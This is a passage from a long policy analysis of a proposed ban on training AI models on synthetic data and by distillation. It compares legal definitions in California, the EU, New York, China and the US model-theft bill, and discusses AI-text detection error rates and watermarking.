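These results are less contradictory than they look. Distillation trains a student to match its teacher on particular prompts, and its effect on other prompts is hard to predict. Refusals have a better chance of surviving when the training data includes them and suits what the student can learn, and when training changes little else. Pathmanathan and Huang traced students' remaining unsafe answers to behaviors of the original model that distillation hadn't removed. Successful attacks fell by 28–35% on average when they picked whichever of eight answers looked least like the original model's, but general ability also declined somewhat.

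Learning from its own text also seems to help a model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training on another model's safety reasoning sometimes improved safety but consistently weakened general reasoning. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), fine-tuning on example answers cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test from 53.4 to 40.4, while self-distillation from a written safety policy left the score nearly unchanged at 54.2. The ban would forbid self-distillation, the less damaging method, but still allow fine-tuning on example answers written by people.

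A company that wants only skills can therefore train a student on a careful model's mathematics and code, and get a capable model that rarely refuses. A ban would stop this wherever a government could enforce it, including in the foreign campaigns that have prompted distillation bills. It would also stop developers from using distillation to pass on refusals or remove knowledge of weapons. Before the government restricts distillation, Sokhansanj wants it to study whether the technique transfers safeguards or strips them. The experiments so far suggest that it can do either, depending on the training data. A requirement to test students before release would address lost safeguards more directly, including those lost through training on human text.

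### What a developer could do instead

A developer could train small models on human data alone, which might be affordable for refusals. At the same rate of $50 for 500 words, it would cost roughly $260,000 to have people write 11,500 pieces of safety reasoning like those in Shi and colleagues' work, at about 300 tokens each. Using a single stock refusal would be much cheaper, but *Safety for Whom?* (2026) cites work in which short, fixed refusals restored a model's tendency to refuse but substantially weakened its reasoning. The loss in general ability is harder to make up, because no person can estimate the probability of each of a hundred thousand possible tokens at every step of a text. The small model would therefore lose the extra information that Hinton and colleagues found so useful.

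The developer could also compress the large model directly by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is how Cruz Filho and colleagues fitted their teacher onto an 8-gigabyte graphics card. Simply rounding the weights isn't training, so the ban allows it. But some methods also adjust the weights to keep each layer's output close to the original's, and a strict court might call that training on model output. Quantising to 4 bits cuts memory only fourfold, and heavier compression usually reduces accuracy. The half-billion-parameter filter, by contrast, has a sixteenth of its teacher's parameters, and the 66-million-parameter one has less than a hundredth.

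Pruning deletes weights or whole parts of the network that seem to contribute little. The pruned model usually needs further training to recover. The ban would allow that training on human text, but the broad reading of "data" would rule out using the original model as a teacher. As with any change to the weights, the developer would have to check that the model still refused the requests it was trained to refuse.

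The last option is to offer only the large model, over the internet. The computing needed per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 23 times as much as a 3-billion-parameter one. Users would need a connection and would have to send their data to the developer, which some hospitals and government offices can't do. Sokhansanj also warns that without lawful distillation, AI development could become concentrated in a few companies with the most computing power and user data. A supporter of the ban might accept that risk, because a developer that keeps the weights can update the safeguards and cut off abusers, whereas anyone who downloads a small open model can train away its refusals.

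## How existing laws define synthetic data and distillation

A legislature could write the sample ban more carefully by borrowing terms from existing texts. California and the European Union make developers disclose synthetic training data. New York has defined distillation, and China permits synthetic data on one condition. A bill in the U.S. Congress would punish one way of obtaining a model's output. Their drafters had aims other than a ban, so the definitions cover different things.

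Three pieces of data from Constitutional AI are useful for testing these definitions: the revised reply to the wifi request, the probabilities a model assigned to (A) and (B) when comparing two new replies, and a person's judgment of which of two model-written replies was more helpful. The sample ban forbids training on any of them.

### California: seed data

California's disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013, applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the state's public. The last of the twelve items in the required summary is whether the developer used "synthetic data generation". The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines this as a process that uses seed data to make artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics" of the original.

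The definition suits statistical tables. Suppose a hospital fits a statistical model to the records of 1,000 patients and uses it to generate 10,000 invented records with about the same spread of ages, diagnoses and blood pressures. The real records are the seed, and the hospital wants the invented ones because they resemble the real ones.

Text from a language model fits the definition less well. A leaflet that a model has rephrased has an obvious seed, but the seed of the revised wifi reply might be the user's request, the model's first reply or the written principle. The researchers wanted the revision to differ from the first reply in the one respect that mattered to them. But the definition requires only "some" shared characteristics, and the revision shares at least one with all three candidates, because the letter e makes up roughly an eighth of most English text. A court could call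 such a resemblance trivial, but the statute sets no threshold. The definition probably excludes the model's label, which consists of two probabilities that don't resemble anything in the labeled text.

The definition of synthetic data can also be read to cover whatever a model writes, including both answers in the human comparison, if the model's training data count as the seed. This reading draws on the statute's description of generative AI as producing content that emulates "the structure and characteristics" of its training data. But the legislature wrote "seed data" in one definition and "training data" in the other, and courts usually presume that different words have different meanings.

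California's definition doesn't mention AI models, so it also covers uncontroversial techniques such as mirroring a photograph or adding noise to a recording, which create artificial data from a seed. A ban that used this definition would therefore forbid those techniques but might allow a model's judgments about harmful replies as training data.

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* also defines "train" to include testing and validating. That breadth makes sense in a disclosure law, because a reader may want to know about test data too, but in a ban it would hamper red-teaming. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", a term it takes from the state's privacy law. That exemption might cover a safety filter, if the filter counts as generative AI at all.

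Developers have had little reason to argue about these definitions, because a disclosure law doesn't penalize them for saying they use synthetic data. OpenAI disclosed in a single sentence that it uses synthetic data, without explaining what it counts as synthetic. Under a ban, a developer who said the same would be admitting to breaking the law, and the exact wording of the definition would be disputed in court.

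### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The duty covers every such model on the EU market, including free and open-source ones. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older models have until August 2027. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

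The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and its instructions. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It also gives a commercial reason to disclose distillation, since doing so may help companies understand how others have used their models. The notice covers every stage of training and explicitly mentions alignment.

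Section 2.5 of the form covers synthetic data, which it describes as data made for training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". Its examples are distillation and alignment, including AI feedback in reinforcement learning. The sample ban leaves open whether a model's judgment counts as synthetic data, but in Europe it does, even when the judgment is only a preference for one response over another.

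The revised wifi reply also belongs in section 2.5, because the model that wrote it and the model that learned from it had different weights, even if they started from the same base. A model wrote every answer in the comparisons of helpfulness, but people judged them, so they fit most naturally in section 2.6, which covers data that people have labelled for the provider and human data used in reinforcement learning. The comparisons of harmlessness belong in 2.5 because a model judged them. The template thus classifies comparisons by who judged them, whereas the sample ban applies to any comparison whose answers a model wrote.

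The word "another" makes it unclear whether section 2.5 covers a model trained on its own rollouts. If people score the rollouts, no other model has contributed anything, and a provider could reasonably leave them out. But the question on the form is broader than the instructions above it. It covers any AI-generated data the provider created to train the model, which includes rollouts. The provider's own unreleased models clearly count as other models, because the form has a separate box for them.

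The template also excludes the use of AI "to clean or enrich data", and gives text descriptions of images as an example. Providers therefore don't have to report every spam filter, but the exclusion also covers a good deal of training on model output, since a model that learns to describe pictures from AI-written captions is imitating the model that wrote them. Rephrased web text, like that in the data for Trinity Large, is a borderline case. A provider could say that the rephrasing enriched existing pages. Section 2.5 probably applies, because the new model trains directly on the rewritten text, but the template's examples don't settle the question.

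The provider must name each model on the market that generated its synthetic data and link to that model's own summary. It must describe any other generating model, including that model's training data if the provider knows it and omitting it would let the provider get round the rest of the form. The European Commission evidently had the laundering of protected text in mind. The form traces the text back one step but doesn't restrict its use.

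It reveals very little about how much synthetic data a provider used. Providers tick one of three size ranges for all their text combined, and the top range starts at 10 trillion tokens. The *K2-Horizon* corpus of 22 trillion tokens would fall in the top range whether 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic or none were. Providers report public data sets in a different section, where they list the large ones by name and link. The developer of a model like *Motif 3*, which took most of its data from NVIDIA's public collections, could therefore report trillions of synthetic tokens without entering them under synthetic data.

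None of this prevents a developer from using Constitutional AI, since the developer only has to tick a box and name some models. As the basis for a ban, section 2.5 would be clearer than California's definition but worse for alignment, because it names AI feedback as a central example. It would not cover RLHF with human judges, at least if a court gave weight to the word "another".

### New York and China

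New York's RAISE Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. As signed in December 2025, it covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered a model made from one of these by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Without that provision, a developer could have avoided the duties by training a large model and releasing only a smaller one distilled from it.

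The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Constitutional AI mostly falls outside this definition. The method does not depend on the model that revised the wifi reply being larger than the one trained on it, and the labels are used in reinforcement learning, which is not usually called supervised. *SafeSteer*, in which a model learns refusals from an altered copy of itself, also falls outside the definition. The small filters trained on Llama Guard's labels come closer to meeting it, since they are smaller than Llama Guard and nearly as good at the one task it performs.

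This wording would work badly in a ban because it depends on the result of the training. If the student turns out much weaker than the teacher, the training doesn't count as distillation, so a developer couldn't know whether it was lawful until it was over. That matters less in a law that imposes duties on finished models. New York amended the act in March 2026, but the December wording is a useful drafting example whether or not it survived.

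By contrast, Article 11 of China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, permits providers to train on synthetic data if they assess its safety. The revised wifi reply would pass easily, but the comparisons might not, because they deliberately include harmful replies. A safety filter needs even worse examples to learn from. An assessor who rejected each dangerous item would remove the examples a model needs to learn what to refuse, so the assessor would have to consider how the data set as a whole affects a model.

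Even that may not be enough, because subliminal learning can pass on traits through data that look harmless. But a condition of this kind has a practical advantage over a ban, because a provider that isn't sure whether a partly edited text is synthetic can assess it instead of having to throw it away or risk an offence.

### A definition built on permission

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), as introduced in the U.S. Congress, centres on the term "model extraction attack" and does not define synthetic data or distillation. The term means the "unauthorized extracting" of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Extraction counts as an attack if the person evades access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of service that specifically forbid training other models on the output.

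Investigators may infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances listed in the bill: their volume and pattern, a focus on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and timing that matches the development of another model. Automated red-teaming can look much the same, since a tester may also send half a million questions about one weakness. The tester is safe only if nobody trains a model on the answers or if the owner of the tested model has agreed.

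The definition of an extraction attack begins with "extracting" and then sets conditions for "such querying", although it hasn't mentioned any querying. Presumably the drafters meant extraction by querying the model. On that reading, a thief who copied the weights from a server would not have committed an extraction attack, though other laws would apply.

The bill protects only American-owned models whose weights are secret and which users reach through the owner's interface. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has open weights, so *K2-Horizon* could train on trillions of its tokens without falling under the definition. The bill targets foreign "entities of concern", which include any foreign company based in or controlled from China, Russia or another designated country, and any foreign person anywhere who carries out an extraction attack.

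That last category is broader than the bill's public image suggests. If a university group in Toronto trained a small safety filter on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's terms forbade it, the group would become an entity of concern, even though Canada is an ally and the filter makes other models safer. An American company that did the same would fall outside the bill and face, at most, a contract dispute. The U.S. government is unlikely to sanction Canadian academics, but it could do so under this definition.

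The bill would not cover Anthropic's own use of Constitutional AI, on three separate grounds: the company is American, owns the model and has authorised itself. All three test items are lawful, and they stay lawful if a developer buys them from another company whose terms allow training. The bill calls authorised training a legitimate research method. A Chinese laboratory that copied only Claude's refusals, without permission, would still commit an attack. Neither the bill nor the sample ban has an exception for safety, but the bill's lack of one matters much less.

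Within 180 days the government would have to assess who has carried out attacks and who runs the networks of fraudulent accounts that make them possible. It would then name the attackers on a public list. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions, and the President could freeze their American assets. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would affect "very few" additional people and entities and cost $35 million through 2031.

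### The campaigns behind the bill

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported large campaigns to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the laboratories involved. The American companies restrict where people may use their models, so the campaigns rely on intermediaries who supply accounts and hide users' locations. The campaigns' operators send many questions through these accounts and train a model on the answers. The technique is the same text-based distillation that developers use to teach small models to refuse.

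On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. It says the government has information that foreign entities, mainly in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It also says the government will share information with companies, develop good defensive practice and explore ways to hold those running the campaigns accountable. A day later the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

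IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo that calls for stronger action, notes that the NSTM-4 memorandum recognises a legitimate role for distillation, including in the development of open models. Public arguments often define distillation less carefully. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, describes it as a process that uses false accounts. Under that description, NVIDIA's merging of its own specialised models wouldn't be distillation, and a legislator who relied on that description could ban a great deal by accident.

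In July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Just Security supports the bill, but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese laboratory's work, and that the debate has so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. It argues for the bill partly on the grounds that an official assessment would fill this gap.

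Indirect extraction can also fall outside any definition based on access. If one laboratory distils Claude and releases the weights of the resulting model, a second laboratory can train on that model's output without querying Claude. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, measures against individual companies can't easily stop this. The sample ban would cover the second laboratory and everyone else who trains on anything a model wrote.

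### Private contracts and public law

Even people who want the bill to pass have criticized its definition. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that it relies heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts. These terms differ between companies, change often, and forbid many things that pose little or no security risk. If violating them can lead to federal sanctions, a company can expand the range of conduct subject to those sanctions by changing its terms.

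Maldonado would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities. She would also add safe harbours to protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. Under her definition, the group in Toronto would not have committed the offence if it had opened its account honestly.

Supporters mainly argue that the harm is large. Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* quotes the committee's chairman, an original sponsor of the bill, who says that China is trying to steal models because it is behind. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the bill closes a loophole in AI chip export controls, since a laboratory that copies a model's abilities needs less computing power. These are good reasons to stop the campaigns,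 but they don't explain why a broken contract should be enough.

A defender could answer better by comparing the rule to trespass. A homeowner decides who may come in, and the law enforces that decision without making the homeowner a legislator. The bill also covers only violations of terms that specifically forbid training, so breaking an unrelated website rule wouldn't count. The President "may" impose sanctions but doesn't have to, and Just Security values that discretion because it leaves room to bargain with a laboratory that agrees to stop.

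The comparison works for access but less well for what the user later does with the answers. A person who enters a house with permission and remembers a recipe on the kitchen wall hasn't trespassed, but the bill treats later use of the answers as part of the attack, even if the user paid for the account and gave a real name. Discretion also does little to help a small laboratory that has to decide beforehand whether a project is safe.

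Fraud seems to be the better test, since the reported campaigns involved it anyway. It would miss a foreign company that opens an account under its own name, in a permitted country, and openly distils the model in breach of the terms. The owner could close the account and sue, which is how most broken contracts are handled. Deleting the clause about terms of service wouldn't be enough, because the clause on access controls also mentions "contractual" ones, so a breach of private terms would still count.

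The two sides also disagree about evidence. Maldonado fears that the public list will depend on what AI companies tell the government, with no independent check, and wants a published summary of the evidence for each name. Just Security expects the reports to make decisions more open than ordinary sanctions are. The version of the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) partly supports Maldonado's fear. It bars the Commerce Department from publishing an owner's confidential information in the list without permission, so a laboratory might be listed without being able to see the queries that led to its listing.

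IAPS proposes toughening the bill by treating the listed entities as having engaged in activity connected to significant theft of trade secrets, which would allow further sanctions, and by barring federal agencies from using their models. Under the present definition, the first proposal would treat some breaches of contract by foreigners as something close to theft. IAPS also wants the government to examine whether antitrust law stops American companies from warning each other about attacks.

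Sanctions could also affect alignment research. Just Security warns that blocking a Chinese laboratory's property would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on its open models, and researchers would presumably face similar questions. Shi and colleagues used a model from DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, to write the safety reasoning for training their small student models. This would not become an extraction attack, because the DeepSeek model was open, but a cautious university might stop using the model.

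Maldonado points out that the Defense Department has a reason to train refusals out of commercial models, possibly by distillation. Its 2026 strategy seeks models without usage policies that limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military questions. She accepts that removing refusals from a properly licensed model is quite different from fraud, and asks Congress to say so in the bill. A definition based on permission already allows this, but the sample ban would forbid it, along with the training that teaches models to refuse.

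### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April, with one amendment, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which IAPS describes as technical, puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge instead of the Secretary of State and leaves the definition of an attack unchanged. In June the sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding the whole bill to the annual defence bill, with the same definition.

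In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the model theft bill. By then, much of the attention had moved to hardware. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three such bills to the defence bill. In early December it was unclear whether the model theft bill would be attached too.

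*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder bill from October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter extraction by foreign adversaries. Such guidance can work with a rough definition because a developer who misreads it has not broken the law.

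## Candidate definitions tested on hard cases

A legislature that wanted a ban would have to write its own definition of synthetic data. There are five obvious ways to do it, each short enough for one sentence:

- By origin: synthetic data is any text, image, label, score or probability that an AI model produced.
- By resemblance: synthetic data is artificial data that imitates some of the statistical characteristics of seed data.
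- By technique: synthetic data is data that a developer obtained through distillation or AI feedback.
- By relation: synthetic data is the output of any AI model other than the one in training.
- By share: a document is synthetic if an AI model produced more than half of its words.

The sample ban is an origin rule with the words "in part" added. The resemblance rule follows California's law, the technique rule follows New York's, and the relation rule takes up the EU template's phrase "another AI model". The share rule comes from research on AI detection. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, write it as a formula. If an AI model wrote $n_{\text{AI}}$ of a text's $T$ tokens, the text counts as AI-generated when

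$$\frac{n_{\text{AI}}}{T} \ge \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is a policy choice, and they complain that researchers often leave it unstated.

In the table, "yes" means that the definition covers the data, so a ban using it would forbid training on them.

| Data | Origin | Resemblance | Technique | Relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text with a model's label | Label only | No | Yes | Label only | No |
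| Human text that a model translated | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human text that a model corrected | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Model's draft that a person rewrote | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Depends how much survives |
| Rollout that people scored | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Rollout that a program scored | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Teacher's probabilities for a human text | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
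| User's chat with a model | Model's replies | Unclear | Depends whose model | Usually | Usually |
| Physics simulation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rotated photograph | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Artificial patient records that protect privacy | Depends on generator | Yes | No | Depends on generator | Depends on generator |
| Web text of unknown origin | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |

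### Photographs, patients and simulations

Like California's definition, the resemblance rule covers harmless data such as a rotated photograph or a hospital's invented patients. The origin rule handles the photograph correctly but treats patient records differently depending on how they were made. A hospital that adds random noise to real ages and test results complies, while one that trains a neural network to invent patients falls under the ban, even if the network protects patients better. Adding noise can fail to hide identities. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, recall that Netflix altered its film-rating data in 2007 to hide its customers' identities, and that the attempt "failed spectacularly".

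In their view, the risk of synthetic data depends at least as much on the assumptions behind it as on how much real data went into it. A simulation built on the laws of gravity can be reliable with almost no real data, whereas data taken straight from real records can mislead if the records were unrepresentative. Rotating a photograph of a cat is safe because an upside-down cat is still a cat, but rotating a handwritten 6 the same way produces a 9 that is still labeled 6. None of the five definitions distinguishes between the two rotations, even though the collapse argument is about bad data.

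This is a good objection to all five definitions, but it doesn't provide a sixth. A court can check a simulation against the laws of gravity, but it has no comparable standard for a model's advice on an ethical dilemma. An offence based on "unsound assumptions" would therefore be very uncertain.

Specialists don't agree on the boundary either, even when they start from the same definition. Cofone and colleagues adopt one from a report for the Royal Society, which covers data generated with a "purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm" for a data science task. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) adopts the same definition but restricts it to data derived from real records, which excludes simulations. A ban that used the report's definition would miss most AI text on the web, because a general chatbot arguably isn't purpose-built and a company that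 has one write its web page isn't doing data science.

### Rollouts and the model next door

The origin and relation rules differ clearly only on rollouts, which are the model's own attempts. That difference matters a great deal because rollouts are the hardest part of alignment training to replace. Under the relation rule, a developer could let the model answer the question about cleaning products, have people score the answers, and train on the result.

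Ordinary RLHF would still be a problem, though, because its reward model is a separate model that learns from the main model's answers. On a strict reading, the developer could reward the rollouts but not train the reward model that scores them. The EU template avoids this by having a separate section for data that people have judged, and a ban would need something similar. The ban would also have to define when a model stops being the same model, because the weights change with every update and developers often train on rollouts from a version that is a few updates old. User chats raise the same question over a longer period, since the replies come from the released model and developers usually want them for training the next one.

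A drafter might replace "other than" with "stronger than" to target companies that copy a better model. Someone would then have to rank the models, which is difficult when one is better at mathematics but worse at law. The rule would forbid training the small models in Shi and colleagues' work on safety reasoning from a larger one. It would also miss subliminal learning, because the teacher in those experiments is usually only as strong as the student, with an unwanted trait added.

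The technique rule restricts rollouts the least, but it is also the easiest to evade. It bans AI feedback and distillation by name, which rules out training a smaller safety filter on a larger filter's labels. It allows developers to scrape any amount of AI-written web text, because scraping isn't deliberate distillation. Developers can also evade the rule by having a model rewrite a novel and calling the process editing.

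The European Commission (2026) settled many similar cases in its July guidelines on another duty in the AI Act, which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. Under the guidelines, content that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic. The duty does not cover single words, data labels, source code, a model's intermediate reasoning, or output that passes between machines without any person seeing it. These exclusions suit a law against deceiving people, but they would produce odd results in a ban on synthetic training data. A rollout that only a program scores would be lawful, but the same rollout would become unlawful once a human rater read it, which is the opposite of what someone worried about machines training machines would want. In deliberative alignment, a developer could train on the reasoning about a safety policy but not on the refusal that follows.

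The Commission also had difficulty classifying AI translations. The law firm Covington reported that the draft guidelines treated an AI translation as a substantive change that needs a mark. According to another firm, Stephenson Harwood, the final version exempts translations. Either position is defensible, because the model produces every word of a translation but the ideas are still the author's.

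### Half of what?

The share rule sensibly keeps a corrected comma or a one-word label from turning a human essay into synthetic data. But the rule needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator affects the result more than the percentage does.

If the limit applies to each document separately, almost the whole alignment set exceeds it, because a model wrote nearly every word of a generated refusal or a revised reply. If it applies to all training data combined, the same documents make up a tiny share. The 3 million tokens of ethical advice that Anthropic used to reduce misconduct would be about one part in seven million of a 22-trillion-token corpus like that of *K2-Horizon*. Synthetic pretraining text, at around 10 trillion tokens, would be about 45% of that corpus. A cap of, say, 20% on all training data would therefore force large cuts in synthetic pretraining text but leave most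 alignment documents unaffected.

A cap on the synthetic share also fits the collapse argument best, since the extra error in Dohmatob and colleagues' analysis grows with the square of that share. It fits the worry about hidden traits worst, because 10,000 lists of numbers were enough to pass a fondness for wolves from one model to another. A developer can also meet a cap by adding human text of any quality. And the law would have to specify whether rollouts, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, count as synthetic data. A model that reasons at length can produce so much text in these attempts that, if they all count, some developers would exceed the cap without generating any pretraining documents.

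None of the five definitions separates alignment from the training that raises general ability. A rollout about bleach and a rollout about algebra have the same origin, technique and relation to the model. They differ only in purpose, so a safety exemption would have to rely on purpose. Dycke and colleagues tested a policy that drew a similar distinction, allowing AI sentences only if the writer had asked for help with language. Two commercial detectors had F1 scores above 0.9 (1 is perfect) at identifying mostly AI-written documents, but fell to about 0.25 under this policy. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title about a similar rule. A regulator would have to establish purpose from the developer's records, and a developer can describe much ordinary training as training in honesty.

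### How much of the web AI has written

Under four of the five definitions, the status of web text is "unknown", and web text probably accounts for more documents than all the other rows of the table combined. Visokay and colleagues estimate an average of 24% for the crawlable web, but the figure varies widely by language and domain. In August 2026 it was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages without any English. It was 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for American government and university addresses.

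*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July. Like Visokay and colleagues, the Pew team ran the free detector Open Pangram on pages from the Common Crawl archive. But Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for the errors of both. That difference probably explains only part of the threefold gap between the two counts, and the teams may also have set different thresholds for flagging a page. Under a legal limit of 25%, a developer could use the English web according to Pew's count but not according to the other.

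The age of the pages also matters. When Pew looked only at pages published since ChatGPT came out, more than a third showed signs of AI. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, counts only new English articles and classed 49.9% of them as primarily AI-generated in the first quarter of 2026. It found little change over five quarters, while Visokay and colleagues report accelerating growth. Both can be right, because if half of all new articles are AI-written, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as they accumulate. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) adds that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI, so labeling one "primarily" AI-generated involves an unstated judgment about how much of it AI wrote.

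### What detectors catch and miss

Synthetic text is harder to detect when a model has rewritten human work than when it has written the whole text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts written wholly by recent models, and neither made a mistake. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and a large set that models had rewritten. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts, but it classified many of the rewritten ones as fully human. The number it missed depended strongly on which version of a model had done the rewriting.

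Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on web pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text online, and counted every flag as a false alarm. They measured misses on collections of known AI text.

| Detector | Material | Human text flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram and GPTZero | Wholly human and wholly AI-written texts | None | None |
| Pangram | Human and AI-rewritten scientific abstracts | 0.02% | 26.5% to 45.2%, by field |
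| Pangram 4 | Web pages from before 2022, and AI text in languages other than English | 0.01% | 29.2% |
| Open Pangram | English web pages from before 2022, and English AI text | 4.5% | 27.5% |

The free detector's makers and users can set its threshold. Visokay and colleagues set it to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of human text on English web pages and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates as well as to prose. It missed 63.7% of AI text in languages other than English.

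Jointly written text causes a different kind of error. Dycke and colleagues collected 362 texts from 99 people, most of them written with a model's help, while software recorded the source of each word. On average, a text switched between human and AI passages about 23 times in some 460 words. When the researchers set the threshold at half, GPTZero flagged 11.5% of the mostly human texts and Pangram 15.5%. Some of these flags were reasonable, since the texts did contain AI passages and the researchers counted a "mixed" verdict as a flag. The detectors were good at finding AI involvement, but a rule based on the share of AI text requires them to measure how much there is. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a similar pattern in essays from before ChatGPT. False alarms were very rare for the verdict "AI", but with GPTZero they increased about tenfold when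 the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

Detection is improving quickly. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could identify both who had written a document's prose and who had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 for 59%, and the best current models for about 91%, with hardly any false accusations. Identifying the source of the ideas could help with an AI draft that a person rewrote, since its ideas may still be the AI's. Cost limits the use of detection at pretraining scale. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's Sol model and $376 with Pangram's current version. At those rates, screening a trillion words would cost roughly $36 million with Sol or $500 million with Pangram. A regulator could check a sample for far less, but a developer who had to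 remove every synthetic page would have to check the whole corpus.

### A million documents

To see how these error rates would affect enforcement, suppose a developer has collected a million documents, 20% of them AI-written, and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI documents and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The detector flags 180,000 of the 200,000 AI documents and 16,000 of the 800,000 human ones, or 196,000 in all. If the developer discards everything flagged, the 20,000 AI documents it missed make up about 2.5% of what remains.

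The chance that a flagged document is human depends on the AI share $\pi$, the catch rate $s$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$P(\text{human}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f} = \frac{0.8\times 0.02}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.02} \approx 8\%$$

When AI text is rare, a larger share of the documents the same detector flags are human-written. On government sites, with an AI share of about 6%, that share would be about 26%. If the false-alarm rate were the 28.5% that Open Pangram reached on bilingual pages, the detector would flag 228,000 human-written documents in the original collection, more than the number of AI documents in it.

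A regulator can learn more about the collection than about any single document. The flagged share is $q=\pi s+(1-\pi)f$, and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.196-0.02}{0.9-0.02} = 20\%$$

The errors cancel out if the regulator knows their size, which makes a share rule for whole collections easier to enforce than any rule about single documents. But a regulator who assumed a 2% false-alarm rate on bilingual text, when the true rate was 28.5%, would see 408,000 flags and estimate the AI share at 44% instead of the true 20%.

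### Watermarks and records

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork because the generating model leaves a deliberate pattern in its text. A language model often has several suitable next words and uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the words fit the pattern more often than they would by chance.

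Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer text. In a simpler design called a red-green watermark, the key might mark half of all words as green at each step, and the model might pick a green word 60% of the time instead of 50%. Over 25 words, that adds an average of 2.5 green words, which is about how much ordinary human text varies by chance. Over 900 words, it adds 90, while chance variation is only about 15. A label such as (A) or (B) is far too short to carry a watermark, and a teacher's probabilities can't carry one because they contain no chosen words.

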